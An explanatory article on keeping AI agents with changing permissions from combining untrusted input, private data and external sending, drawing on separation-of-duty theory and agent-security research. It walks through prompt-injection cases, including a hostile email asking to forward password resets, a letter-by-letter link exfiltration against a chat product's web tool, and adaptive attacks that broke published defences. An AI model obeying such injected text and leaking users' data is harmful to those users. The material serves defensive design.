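# Enforcing forbidden capability combinations on agents whose permissions change during a task

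## What is a forbidden combination of capabilities?

A forbidden combination is a set of capabilities that no single agent may combine, even though it may have any one of them alone. A capability is the right to perform one kind of action, such as reading private files or sending email. Businesses have long used similar rules to prevent fraud. For example, the employee who orders goods may not also approve the payment. In the 1970s computer scientists brought the idea into access control, the part of a system that decides who may do what. Developers of AI agents took it up in 2025 to prevent data theft, because an agent that reads text from strangers, reads its user's private data and can send messages out gives a stranger a way to steal that data.

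An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop. Ordinary software around the model gives it a list of tools, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. The model reads the user's request and writes a call to one of the tools. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, the text the model reads before it writes again. The model then writes the next call, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft stresses that agents chain calls across several systems while no single human approves each step.

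The weak point is the context window, where the user's request, a stranger's web page and a private file become one run of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets to some address, the model may therefore follow it. Willison had earlier named this attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

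### Principals, roles, sessions and monitors

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the "unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, a running program or an AI agent. With agents, though, Microsoft observes that teams often fail to settle whether the agent acts under its own identity, its user's, or some mix of the two. It recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner.

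A permission is one particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file rather than writing to it. Saltzer and Schroeder used "capability" more narrowly, for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to access an object. Writers on AI agents use it for any kind of permission, which is what it means in "forbidden combination of capabilities".

Assigning permissions one at a time is tedious in a large organisation, so administrators group them into roles. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual scheme. Users get permissions through their roles, and one user may have several roles. During a session, a user can activate some of these roles and not others, so the active permissions may be fewer than those the user's roles provide in total.

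The component that enforces all this is usually called a reference monitor, or monitor for short, as in the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals*. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured it as a guard at a door in the wall around each protected object. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools and allows or denies each call. It has to be outside the model because hostile text can sway the model's decisions. Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for complete mediation, which means that the monitor checks every access. If a system stores the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result when the authority changes.

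### Separation of duty

One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles is separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited this observation to Roger Needham, who made it in 1973. If different people, programs or organisations hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

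The principle later became known as separation of duty, and its standard example comes from David Clark and David Wilson, who in 1987 described how a company buys goods. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell it in four steps:

1. Order the goods and record the details of the order.
2. Record the arrival of the invoice and check it against the order.
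3. Verify that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorise payment to the supplier.

An employee who could do all four steps of a purchase could order from a company that does not exist and pay it. Clark and Wilson split the work among different people because a computer can check that its records agree with one another, but not that a crate has arrived. If different people make the entries, the records should match what happened unless those people conspire.

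In Li and colleagues' general form, a task has *n* steps and the policy requires at least *k* different users, where *k* is no larger than *n*. For the four-step purchase, they suggest requiring three users and forbidding whoever orders the goods from authorising the payment. If permissions alone must enforce the policy, no *k* − 1 users may together have all the permissions that the task requires. When *k* is 2, no single user may have them all, so the full set is a forbidden combination.

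### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is a forbidden combination of three capabilities for AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In his example, an attacker emails someone's AI assistant, claiming that the owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted. An agent that can read the inbox and send mail has all three capabilities, so it could forward the messages to the attacker.

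Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such data thefts since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. Those fixes don't protect people who connect tools from different sources themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes this easy to do. Willison advised these people to avoid the combination altogether.

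Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can make models detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

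A task that needs all three properties requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta uses "new session" to mean a fresh context window, so "session" has a broader meaning than in role-based access control. It determines which text remains in the model's context as well as which permissions are active. Meta also permits some switches from one pair of properties to another within a session.

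The rule is meant to stop an attack like this one on a hypothetical Email-Bot. A spam message contains instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack. Without A, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, so the instructions never reach its context window. Without B, it has nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

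Property C is wider than the third part of the trifecta because it includes changing state, for example by overwriting files. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because the trifecta covered only data theft. But he objected to a diagram in which Meta marked every pair of properties as "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter much, as in a sandbox. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk", which seems more accurate. Meta also warns that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

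The rule has an expiry condition, and by August 2026 there was some evidence that it was closer to being met. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts, built on 72 scenarios, against three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent ran in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions before they run. None of the attempts succeeded. Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any reviewing model could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step before running the tests.

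How far the result generalizes also depends on how freely the attackers could adapt. In an October 2025 paper that Willison had reviewed, researchers from several laboratories broke 12 published defences by refining their attacks over many attempts. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. OpenAI follows the trifecta approach in Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The mode restricts the outbound requests that could carry data away, but it does not solve prompt injection.

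### An office agent with three capabilities

Take an office agent that can have three capabilities:

- **U:** read untrusted content, such as web pages and mail from outsiders.
- **S:** read private data, such as contracts and personnel files.
- **X:** send externally, by email or any other route.

The forbidden combination is {U, S, X}, but any two of the three are allowed. An agent with U and S can compare a supplier's offer with the firm's contracts but cannot pass anything on. An agent with U and X can browse and fill in forms, but has no secrets that could leak. An agent with S and X can send a confidential report to the auditor, with no hostile text present that could divert it. S and X are narrower than Meta's B and C because S excludes access to sensitive systems and X excludes changes of state. Like the trifecta, the example covers data theft but not sabotage.

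At any step, such an agent has a held set, which contains the capabilities it has now, and a used set, which contains those it has exercised so far. An agent that holds all three capabilities but has only opened a contract has the used set {S}. If it reads a web page and then loses web access, U leaves the held set but stays in the used set.

A single tool can provide more than one capability. Reading an inbox exercises both U and S, because anyone can send mail to it and the mail is private. Willison pointed to a GitHub tool that provided all three. It could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private code repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request.

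A subtler case came to light in July 2026. Anthropic had restricted the web-reading tool in its Claude chat product so that the model could not make up an address containing stolen data. The tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and text telling the model to find the user's profile by navigating letter by letter. The sequence of page requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The tool was supposed to have only U, but it also had X. Any enforcement scheme that relies on a mistake like this about a tool's capabilities will fail, even if the scheme is otherwise sound.

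Separation of duty and the agent rules both forbid any one principal from holding the whole set of capabilities, but they guard against different failures. Ferraiolo and colleagues aim to reduce fraud by employees, so they deny every individual the authority to commit it alone. Willison and Meta mainly worry about an otherwise trustworthy agent being misled by someone else's text. Saltzer and Schroeder's phrase covers both, since an employee's fraud is a breach of trust and an agent is hijacked through deception.

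A dishonest clerk is dangerous from the first day, but an agent under this threat becomes dangerous only when it reads the hostile text, so the attack can't have affected anything it sent earlier. Splitting work between people helps because fraud then requires an accomplice, who may refuse or tell someone. Splitting it between agents protects less if one agent's output can pass the hostile text to the next.

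### Why permissions change during a task

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should run with only the privileges its job needs. An agent whose job has stages needs different privileges at each stage, so Microsoft recommends just-in-time elevation. The agent keeps a minimal role as its baseline and gains further permissions only when the work requires them, through a temporary role, a short-lived token or an approval for a single action. It returns to the baseline when the workflow ends. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. In the same guidance, Microsoft notes that an agent's connections to a mailbox, a file store, a ticket queue and a code base can each seem harmless when reviewed alone, but together let the agent do things that nobody approved as a whole.

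Users also change permissions, sometimes with a keystroke. Anthropic's *permission modes* for Claude Code determine which actions the agent may take without asking, and the user can switch modes at any point in a session. Approving a plan switches the session from a mode that blocks source code edits to one that allows them. When the agent asks to run a single shell command, the prompt may include an option that approves the command and also puts the whole session into auto mode. An administrator's setting can take a running session out of auto mode. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans begin in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

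Saltzer and Schroeder thought in 1975 that rules for changing permissions mattered at least as much as the permissions themselves. They wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change. The same question applies to an agent that can ask for new permissions during a task.

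Suppose the office agent starts with U so that it can read a supplier's web page. It asks for the contracts folder, and the user grants S for ten minutes. U expires, then S expires, and the user approves X so that the agent can write to the supplier. The held set goes from {U} to {U, S} to {S} to {X} and never contains all three capabilities.

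## When does a limit on each step fail over a whole session?

A per-step limit looks only at what an agent holds or requests at the present step, so it would allow every step that the office agent took in writing to its supplier. Yet when the agent writes its message, its context window contains both a stranger's web page and the firm's contracts. Whether the agent has gathered the forbidden combination depends on what "gathered" means. Call the combination *F*, here {U, S, X}. There are four reasonable readings:

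- **Held together:** at some single step, the agent holds all of *F*.
- **Held over the session:** the agent holds each capability in *F* at some time, so the union of its held sets contains *F*.
- **Used over the session:** the agent exercises each capability at some time, so its used set ends up containing *F*.
- **Linked use:** the agent exercises them all, and data passes from one use to the next. For the office agent, this means that hostile text read under U prompts a message sent under X that carries private data read under S.

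An agent can use only the capabilities it holds. If it makes linked use of all three capabilities, it has therefore used, and so held, all three over the session. An agent that holds all three at the same time has also held them all over the session, but it may not have used them all, since it could hold them all day and only open one contract.

Theft happens through linked use, when an agent passes what it gets from one capability to another. Designers often check for other kinds of forbidden combination instead because they are easier to detect. For example, the permission system in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) filters an agent's proposed permissions so that it never holds the whole lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally) at once. This is enough if the agent's permissions stay fixed,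 but not if the system recalculates them mid-task and leaves the old text in the context, because the agent can still use what it read under its earlier permissions.

### Nested sets and swaps

Suppose that for any two steps of a session, one held set contains the other. The largest held set then contains all the others, so it equals the union over the session. If the union contains *F*, so does the held set at some step, and a check at that step detects it. Per-step checks therefore have no misses and no false alarms for holding *F* over the session. They also rule out use of the whole combination, because an agent can use only the capabilities it holds.

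A miss requires two steps whose sets are not nested, which means that each has a capability the other lacks. Call this a swap. Take an agent that holds {U, X} and later {U, S}:

1. At the first step it holds two capabilities, which the rule allows.
2. At the second step it again holds two, which the rule also allows.
3. The union is {U, S, X}, the forbidden combination.

The two steps don't have to be adjacent. If the agent goes from {U, X} to {U} and then to {U, S}, the first change only removes a capability and the second only adds one. A monitor that compares each held set only with the one just before it will find that one always contains the other, so it will miss the swap of X for S.

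Some swaps are harmless. An agent that goes from {U} to {S} has only ever held U and S, which is an allowed combination. If an agent goes from {U} to {U, S} to {S}, the middle set contains everything it ever held, so a check at that step would find any forbidden combination. To catch every possible forbidden combination, per-step checks need one held set that contains all the others. Such a set always exists if every grant comes before every revocation, so a per-step limit can fail only if a grant comes with or after a revocation.

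That pattern is common. Under the just-in-time elevation that Microsoft recommends, an agent with baseline U gains S for one stage, returns to the baseline, and gains X for another stage. The sets it holds include {U, S} and {U, X}, neither of which contains the other. These temporary permissions support least privilege, but they also make a per-step limit fail over the whole session.

Li and colleagues described a company that forbids whoever orders goods from authorising the payment. Bob, an employee, places an order. The company then revokes his permission to order and gives him permission to authorise payments. He authorises the payment for his earlier order, breaking the rule without ever having both permissions at the same time.

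Li and colleagues use a formal definition of safety that covers one state of the system at a time, so it would not rule out Bob's fraud. An administrator who tests the result of each change before making it would approve both changes that let Bob commit the fraud.

The danger is that Bob pays for an order he left open when his permissions changed; paying for somebody else's order does no harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the company either remove all active orders that involve a permission before revoking it, or keep a history of who did what on each active order. An agent's context window corresponds to the open order, so the equivalent of removing active orders is clearing the context before the permissions change.

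Per-step checks can also fail when no permission changes, if the limit is on a running total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-30B agent a calendar-sharing task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose still let 20 of 60 runs exceed it. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure prevented every overrun and blocked none of the 60 harmless runs. A Gemma-4 agent never exceeded the limit, even with no guard, so how often the gap causes harm depends on the model.

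### Why order matters

An agent that holds {U, X} and then {U, S} has the same union of capabilities as one that holds {U, S} and then {U, X}, but the second order is much more dangerous. In the first order, the agent can read a web page, send a message and then open a contract, so nothing from the contract is in its context when it sends the message. In the second, it can read the page, open the contract and then send a message, so a hostile instruction on the page can make it send the contract's contents to an attacker.

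With one use each of U, S and X, there are six possible orders:

| Order of use | Hostile text in context at the send? | Private data in context at the send? |
|---|---|---|
| U, S, X | Yes | Yes |
| S, U, X | Yes | Yes |
| U, X, S | Yes | No |
| S, X, U | No | Yes |
| X, U, S | No | No |
| X, S, U | No | No |

Hostile instructions can make the agent send out private data only in the two orders where X comes last. In the order S, X, U, the agent also sends private data, but before any stranger's text could influence it.

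Agents repeat actions in real sessions, which makes exposure more likely. The agent is exposed if any send comes after both a U and an S. With two uses of each capability, 66 of the 90 possible orders include such a send, so an agent that uses the capabilities in any order will usually end up exposed.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proved results about order in a formal model of agents and checked every step with the proof assistant Isabelle. In the model, a trusted planner fixes the agent's tool calls in advance. The attacker writes the untrusted text and decides which parts of it the language model obeys, and when. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure if the attacker can tell apart only those secrets it could also tell apart by interacting with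 the reference agent. This definition allows an assistant to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, if that is its job.

Two of Dongol's examples differ mainly in the order of the agent's actions. In both, the monitor allows one sent message per run. One agent sends the user's calendar before it reads any outside mail. This uses up the allowance, so the monitor denies any send that a hostile email could later prompt. The other agent reads the mail first. A hostile email makes it send a private reset code, and the monitor then denies the reply that the user wanted.

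A rule based on the order of steps still only approximates whether the agent used them together. If an agent reads a hostile page and a contract and then sends an innocent message, the rule will block that message too. Even a more precise monitor can't always pick out only the harmful messages. Pandey and colleagues proved that, for some leaks, a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any of them. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal which slots are free but not why the others are busy. It offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when the busy slot is a confidential interview. Each run is compliant by itself, and the leak appears only when the two are compared.

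When nine language models judged one action at a time, they let the scheduling leak through in 267 of 270 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight of them flagged the leak every time, and the ninth, Llama-4-Maverick, flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. A monitor that has to decide during a single session must therefore either miss some leaks or block some harmless messages.

### A one-way switch within a session

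Meta's Rule of Two makes an exception for some switches within a session. An agent may start with untrusted inputs and external communication so it can use the internet, then make a one-way switch to private data "by disabling communication when accessing internal systems". In the office agent's terms, it holds {U, X} and then {S}, or {U, S} if it can still read outside text.

Over the whole session, this agent holds all three capabilities and may well use them all, so the exception breaks the rule if "satisfies" means "uses at some time". Meta defends the exception by considering whether the uses are linked, and tells developers to stop an attack from completing the path from untrusted input through private data to an external effect. The agent may process untrusted input (U) and cause external effects (X) in any order, but it reads private data (S) only after both, so no send follows the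 private read. Meta's claim is therefore correct, but it depends on several conditions.

The agent must start with nothing private in its context. Dongol tested three versions of an agent that reads an untrusted email and a secret, and at some point gives up the ability to send:

- If it gives up sending after reading both, a hostile email can make it send the secret first.
- If it gives up sending after the email but before the secret, the secret is safe, but a hostile email can still make it send private data that was already in its memory, such as data kept from an earlier session.
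- If it gives up sending before the email, it is secure whatever text the attacker writes and whenever the model obeys it, as long as each injection makes only one call.

Meta's switch matches the middle version. In a separate example, a web research assistant, Meta does recommend using a browser without preloaded session data and limiting private information beyond the user's initial prompt. The prompt is still a gap, because a user who pastes a contract into it has put private data in the context before the switch.

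After the switch, the agent must not regain the ability to send while the old context remains. Dongol proved that a looping agent leaks data if the user's next request restores this ability while the previous email is still in the context. Restoring it in a new model session is safe if the new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content. A memory feature that retrieves old text would break that condition. Clearing the hostile text is enough if the agent won't read any more of it before sending. If the agent will return to the web, the session must clear the private data too.

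Disabling communication also has to close every route out. As the attack on Claude's web-reading tool showed, the choice of which page to read can carry information. In another of Dongol's examples, the monitor blocks outgoing calls, but an injected program picks which page to read according to a secret, so the agent leaks information about the secret if the attacker can see which pages it reads. Meta deals with this in its travel assistant example by barring the agent from visiting addresses it has constructed itself. For the one-way switch, it is simpler to remove live web access altogether and go to {S}. Other agents are also a route out, because a check on each agent alone misses text that moves between them, as *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) points out.

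Finally, the agent reaches the internal systems with hostile text still in its context. Meta's third property covers changing state as well as communicating, so disabling communication alone would leave a hijacked agent free to alter or delete records. The switch satisfies the rule only if internal access is read-only. Willison's objection to the "safe" label also applies to the earlier stage.

### Authority that can only shrink

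Some designs from 2026 avoid swaps by never letting authority grow. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each agent that delegates to another to pass on a subset of its own capabilities. If *K*₁ is the first agent's set, then *K*₂ ⊆ *K*₁, *K*₃ ⊆ *K*₂, and so on, so the union of all the sets is *K*₁. Checking *K*₁ is therefore enough for the whole chain, and a tool can do this using the written policy before anything runs. Expiry dates don't change this because they only remove capabilities.

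IntentCap, proposed in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), similarly issues leases that can narrow the user's authority but never widen it, and each subtask gets less authority than its parent had. A parent with capabilities {U, S} may have one subtask with {U} and another with {S}. Neither set contains the other, but both lie within the parent's, so a check on the parent limits what the subtasks can hold between them.

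*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls this idea "authority monotonicity" and lists it among five properties that long-running agents should preserve. Only 72 of the works dealt with authority at all.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme. An organisation first sets a static policy that defines the most the agent may ever do. For each request, a gateway outside the model issues a short-lived certificate based on what the user asked for. If the user wants a summary of some records, the certificate covers reading and summarising, and the gateway hides the export tool. The gateway accepts a call only if both the certificate and the static policy allow it, so even a badly wrong certificate can't authorise anything outside the static policy.

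If the static policy lacks one of U, S and X, the agent can never gather the combination, however its certificates change. But organisations often make the static policy broad so that one agent can serve several workflows, and a broad policy may contain all three. Certificates don't solve this problem, because each has to be a subset of the static policy but not of the previous certificate. Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks the agent to find duplicate records and then delete the one the user approves. The gateway issues one certificate for reading and summarising and later another for deleting, which is a swap, as in Bob's case. To make per-step checks exact, the gateway would have to apply the combination rule to the static policy itself, or else make every new certificate a subset of the previous one.

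How closely a certificate fits the request is a separate matter. Zhu and Wang recorded no completed unsafe actions in end-to-end trials with language models, but the system still accepted unsafe requests as drafts at rates of 9% to 27%.

Shrinking an agent's authority can also work when it starts with the whole combination. Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The office agent would start with {U, S, X} and drop to {U, S} when it opened its first outside email. A rule against holding all three together would reject this agent at the first step, even though its context never contains untrusted text while it can send.

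The theorem covers every plan, but it assumes that each injection is a single call, that the attacker can't see which calls the monitor denied, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's response. It also doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Under these conditions, the agent can read private files and outside mail in any order, but it can't answer the mail, because the reply would come after the read.

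## Do mutually exclusive roles prevent the combination?

Business software usually enforces separation of duty with mutually exclusive roles. An administrator declares, for example, that nobody may have both the ordering role and the payment role, and the system refuses any assignment that breaks the rule. Such rules can stop an agent from holding a forbidden combination at any one moment, as long as no single role contains the whole combination and the rules cover every group of roles that together contain it. Even then, an agent can still acquire the capabilities in the combination at different times.

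The usual form is static exclusion, which stops a principal from belonging to both roles. Activation exclusion is looser, letting a principal belong to both roles but not activate both in one session.

### The objective and the rule that serves it

Li and colleagues separate what a company wants from the rule it uses to get it. The objective is about permissions, and it covers groups of users. No *k* − 1 users may together have all *n* permissions that a sensitive task needs. For every choice of users *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ₋₁:

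perms(*u*₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(*u*ₖ₋₁) ⊉ {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, where 1 < *k* ≤ *n*

The exclusion rule is about roles, and it looks at one user at a time. No user may be a member of *t* or more of *m* listed roles. For every user *u*:

|roles(*u*) ∩ {*r*₁, …, *r*ₘ}| < *t*, where 1 < *t* ≤ *m*

An ordinary pair of mutually exclusive roles has *t* = *m* = 2.

The US standard for role-based access control calls the exclusion rules "separation of duty". Li and colleagues think this is dangerous because an administrator may write the rules without stating the objective, and then nobody can tell whether the rules achieve it. Rules that work can also stop working when someone adds a permission to a role. The same can happen with an agent's tools, because an update can give a tool a new function while the rules about that tool stay the same.

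For the office agent, *k* is 2 and the permissions are U (read untrusted content), S (read private data) and X (send externally). If each permission has its own role, the right rule is *t* = *m* = 3, so no agent may have all three roles. Li and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind is exact when *k* is 2, meaning that it rejects every unsafe assignment and no safe one. Setting *t* to 2 would also be safe, but it would stop an agent from having any two of the roles together, which would rule out most useful agents.

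### A worked example

Li and colleagues apply this to the four-step purchase. The company wants at least three people to be involved in the whole task, and at least two in ordering and paying. It has five roles and three employees:

| Role | Permission | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Order goods | Carl |
| Quality | Order goods | Bob |
| Warehouse | Confirm delivery | Alice |
| Accounting | Check the invoice | Bob |
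| Finance | Authorise payment | Alice |

Nobody can both order and pay, so the company has achieved its second aim. But Alice and Bob have all four permissions between them, so two people could pay for goods that never existed. Three rules prevent this:

1. Nobody may be in two or more of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance.
2. Nobody may be in both Engineering and Finance.
3. Nobody may be in both Quality and Finance.

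Under Rule 1, one person must confirm delivery, another must check the invoice and a third must pay, because each of these permissions belongs to only one role. Rules 2 and 3 separate ordering from paying. The company needs both rules because two roles can order goods.

Alice breaks Rule 1. If Carl takes over the warehouse from her, the assignments satisfy all three rules, and no two employees together have all four permissions.

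Rule 1 is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose Alice had the Warehouse and Accounting roles, Bob had Finance and Carl had Engineering. The whole task would still require all three people, but Rule 1 would forbid Alice's combination of roles. Li and colleagues proved that some excess strictness is unavoidable whenever *k* is more than 2 and less than *n*. They give a procedure that lists the least restrictive single rules. For Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, it produces four rules, each of which leaves a different role unconstrained, and the administrator has to choose one.

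### How hard the checks are

Checking the objective directly is coNP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Once someone names the *k* − 1 users involved in a violation, however, it is easy to confirm by combining their permissions and checking whether the full set is there.

Li and colleagues use the set cover problem to show that finding such users can be hard. That problem asks whether some *B* sets from a given collection together contain every item on a list. They turn each item into a permission and each set into a user who has the permissions for its items, and let *k* be *B* + 1. The state is unsafe exactly when *B* sets cover the list, so a fast method for checking the objective would also solve set cover quickly.

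The difficulty comes from the number of groups of users to check. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. When *k* is 2, the bank can check its users one at a time. When *k* is 3, it has to check about 800 million pairs, and when *k* is 4, more than 10 trillion groups of three.

Exclusion rules take much less computation to check. The system counts how many of the listed roles each user has and compares the count with *t*, which takes polynomial time. When a user gains a role, the system needs to recount only that user's roles.

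But someone also has to verify that the rules secure the objective, for every way in which users might be assigned to roles. This is coNP-complete too, even when every rule excludes just a pair of roles and *k* is 2. The proof uses a version of the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each part of the formula either requires at least one of three variables to be true or forbids two variables from both being true. Li and colleagues translate it as follows:

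- Each variable becomes a role, and "true" means that the user is a member.
- A part that requires one of three variables becomes a permission that all three roles provide.
- A part that forbids two variables from both being true becomes a pair of exclusive roles.

A choice of values that satisfies the formula is then a set of roles that gives one user every permission without breaking a rule.

Li and colleagues also translate the problem in the other direction, from roles into SAT, because SAT solvers handle most instances efficiently. To test whether the purchasing rules stop one user from both ordering and paying, the solver searches for a user who is in Engineering or Quality, is in Finance, and breaks neither Rule 2 nor Rule 3. It finds none. If the company had left out Rule 3, the solver would return Quality and Finance, the pair of roles that the remaining rules allow one user to hold.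 For larger *k*, the formula has a separate copy of the variables for each of the *k* − 1 users.

The main practical argument for exclusion rules over direct checks is that users join and leave roles often, but the company has to repeat this verification only when a role's permissions or the role hierarchy change.

The argument is weak for a single agent. Since *k* is 2, a monitor can list the agent's permissions and compare them with the forbidden combination, without any exclusion rules. The amount of computation this check takes matters more if the policy is that no two or three agents may hold the combination between them, which is sensible when agents pass text to one another.

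Checking permissions directly also has a security benefit. Ahn and Sandhu point out in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints* that if a policy names only conflicting roles, an administrator can put two conflicting permissions into one role by mistake or out of malice. A policy that names conflicting permissions catches this. They also suggest forbidding any role from containing a conflicting pair, since otherwise administrators may create roles that nobody is allowed to join.

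### Permissions that appear in several roles

Rule 3 in the purchasing example is needed only because a second role can order goods, so it is easy to forget. Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described the general problem in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997). Suppose roles P and Q are mutually exclusive, and Q has permissions *b* and *c*. If role R also has *b* and role S also has *c*, a member of P can get both of Q's permissions by joining R and S.

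Kuhn's remedy is complete exclusion. If a role is exclusive with any other role, none of its permissions may appear anywhere else. He proved that static exclusion under this condition prevents any one user from having all the permissions for a task if those permissions are split between mutually exclusive roles.

He also considered a weaker condition, partial exclusion, under which each of two exclusive roles must have at least one permission that the other lacks. This condition is necessary, since a role that contained all the other's permissions would give its members both sets without their joining the second role. But it isn't sufficient, because it does nothing about R and S.

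Complete exclusion is sufficient to prevent the combination, but not necessary. The purchasing roles violate it because both Engineering and Quality can order goods. The three rules still work because they cover both roles. Complete exclusion would be hard to apply to agents, whose tools often overlap. It is more practical to list every minimal group of tools that together provide the forbidden combination, and forbid each group.

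Suppose the office agent could have these five tools, with each tool treated as a role:

| Tool | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Web reader | U |
| Contracts folder | S |
| Outgoing mail | X |
| Inbox | U and S |
| Shell | U, S and X |

Two of the minimal groups are easy to forbid. One rule bars the agent from having the web reader, the contracts folder and outgoing mail together, and a second bars it from having both the inbox and outgoing mail. An administrator who thought of the inbox only as private data would miss the second rule.

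The remaining group is the shell by itself, a tool that runs whatever commands the agent writes. On an ordinary computer, those commands can download a web page, open a private file and upload it somewhere. No exclusion rule can prevent this, because every such rule allows a principal to have at least one role from its list, and this agent has only one. Even if the shell were exclusive with every other tool, the agent could still do all three with the shell alone.

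Li and colleagues proved a general result that, ignoring role hierarchies, no set of exclusion rules can secure the objective if some *k* − 1 roles together contain all *n* permissions. When *k* is 2, a single role with all *n* permissions is enough to make the objective impossible to secure. Kuhn reached a related conclusion about the "root" role that many computer systems give their administrators. If any two roles are mutually exclusive, no role may inherit all the others, as a root role does. A shell with the user's full access is close to a root role.

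The solution is to limit what the tool can do. For example, a shell in a sandbox with no network connection can't send anything out. The operating system has to enforce that limit, because a rule about who may have the shell doesn't control what the shell does once an agent has it.

Bundles of roles can cause a similar failure. In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino describe a senior role that inherits the permissions of two exclusive roles. If the system doesn't count members of the senior role as members of the junior ones, a user can join the senior role and have both sets of permissions without breaking the rule. Ferraiolo and colleagues prevent this for static exclusion by counting inherited membership. For activation exclusion, Li, Byun and Bertino found that the later standard checks only the roles a user activates explicitly, so a user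 can still get both sets of permissions through inheritance. For the same reason, a monitor for agents should unpack any plugin or preset profile into its individual capabilities before it applies a combination rule.

### Activation exclusion

In Ferraiolo and colleagues' formal definition, an activation rule names a set of roles and a number *n*, and no session may have *n* or more of those roles active. Li and colleagues argue that such rules don't enforce separation of duty. Each session belongs to one user, so any task that requires two people also requires at least two sessions. A dishonest employee can therefore activate the ordering role and place an order in one session, then log out and activate the payment role and pay in a new one, without breaking the rule in either session.

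Ahn and Sandhu distinguish this from a stricter version that counts the active roles across all of a user's open sessions. The stricter version stops an employee from ordering in one window while paying in another. The employee can still order, log out, and then log back in to pay, because the rule counts only current sessions.

An agent may not need a new session either. The proposed standard includes functions for dropping and adding active roles during a session, so an agent could drop the role with X and activate the one with S. The rule allows this swap because the two roles are never active together. Static exclusion has the same weakness if an administrator can change the agent's memberships during a task, as with the employee who ordered goods and was then moved to payments.

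Ferraiolo and colleagues defend activation exclusion mainly as a way to apply least privilege. Users have different permissions at different times, and no permission lasts longer than the work that needs it, which they call "timely revocation of trust". In their example, an employee is authorized for both the cashier and cashier supervisor roles, and supervisors can approve corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the employee must first drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close.

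The example works because dropping the role also closes the drawer, so the new supervisor has no open drawer of their own to correct. When an agent drops a role, the information it gathered in that role stays in its context window unless the system also clears it.

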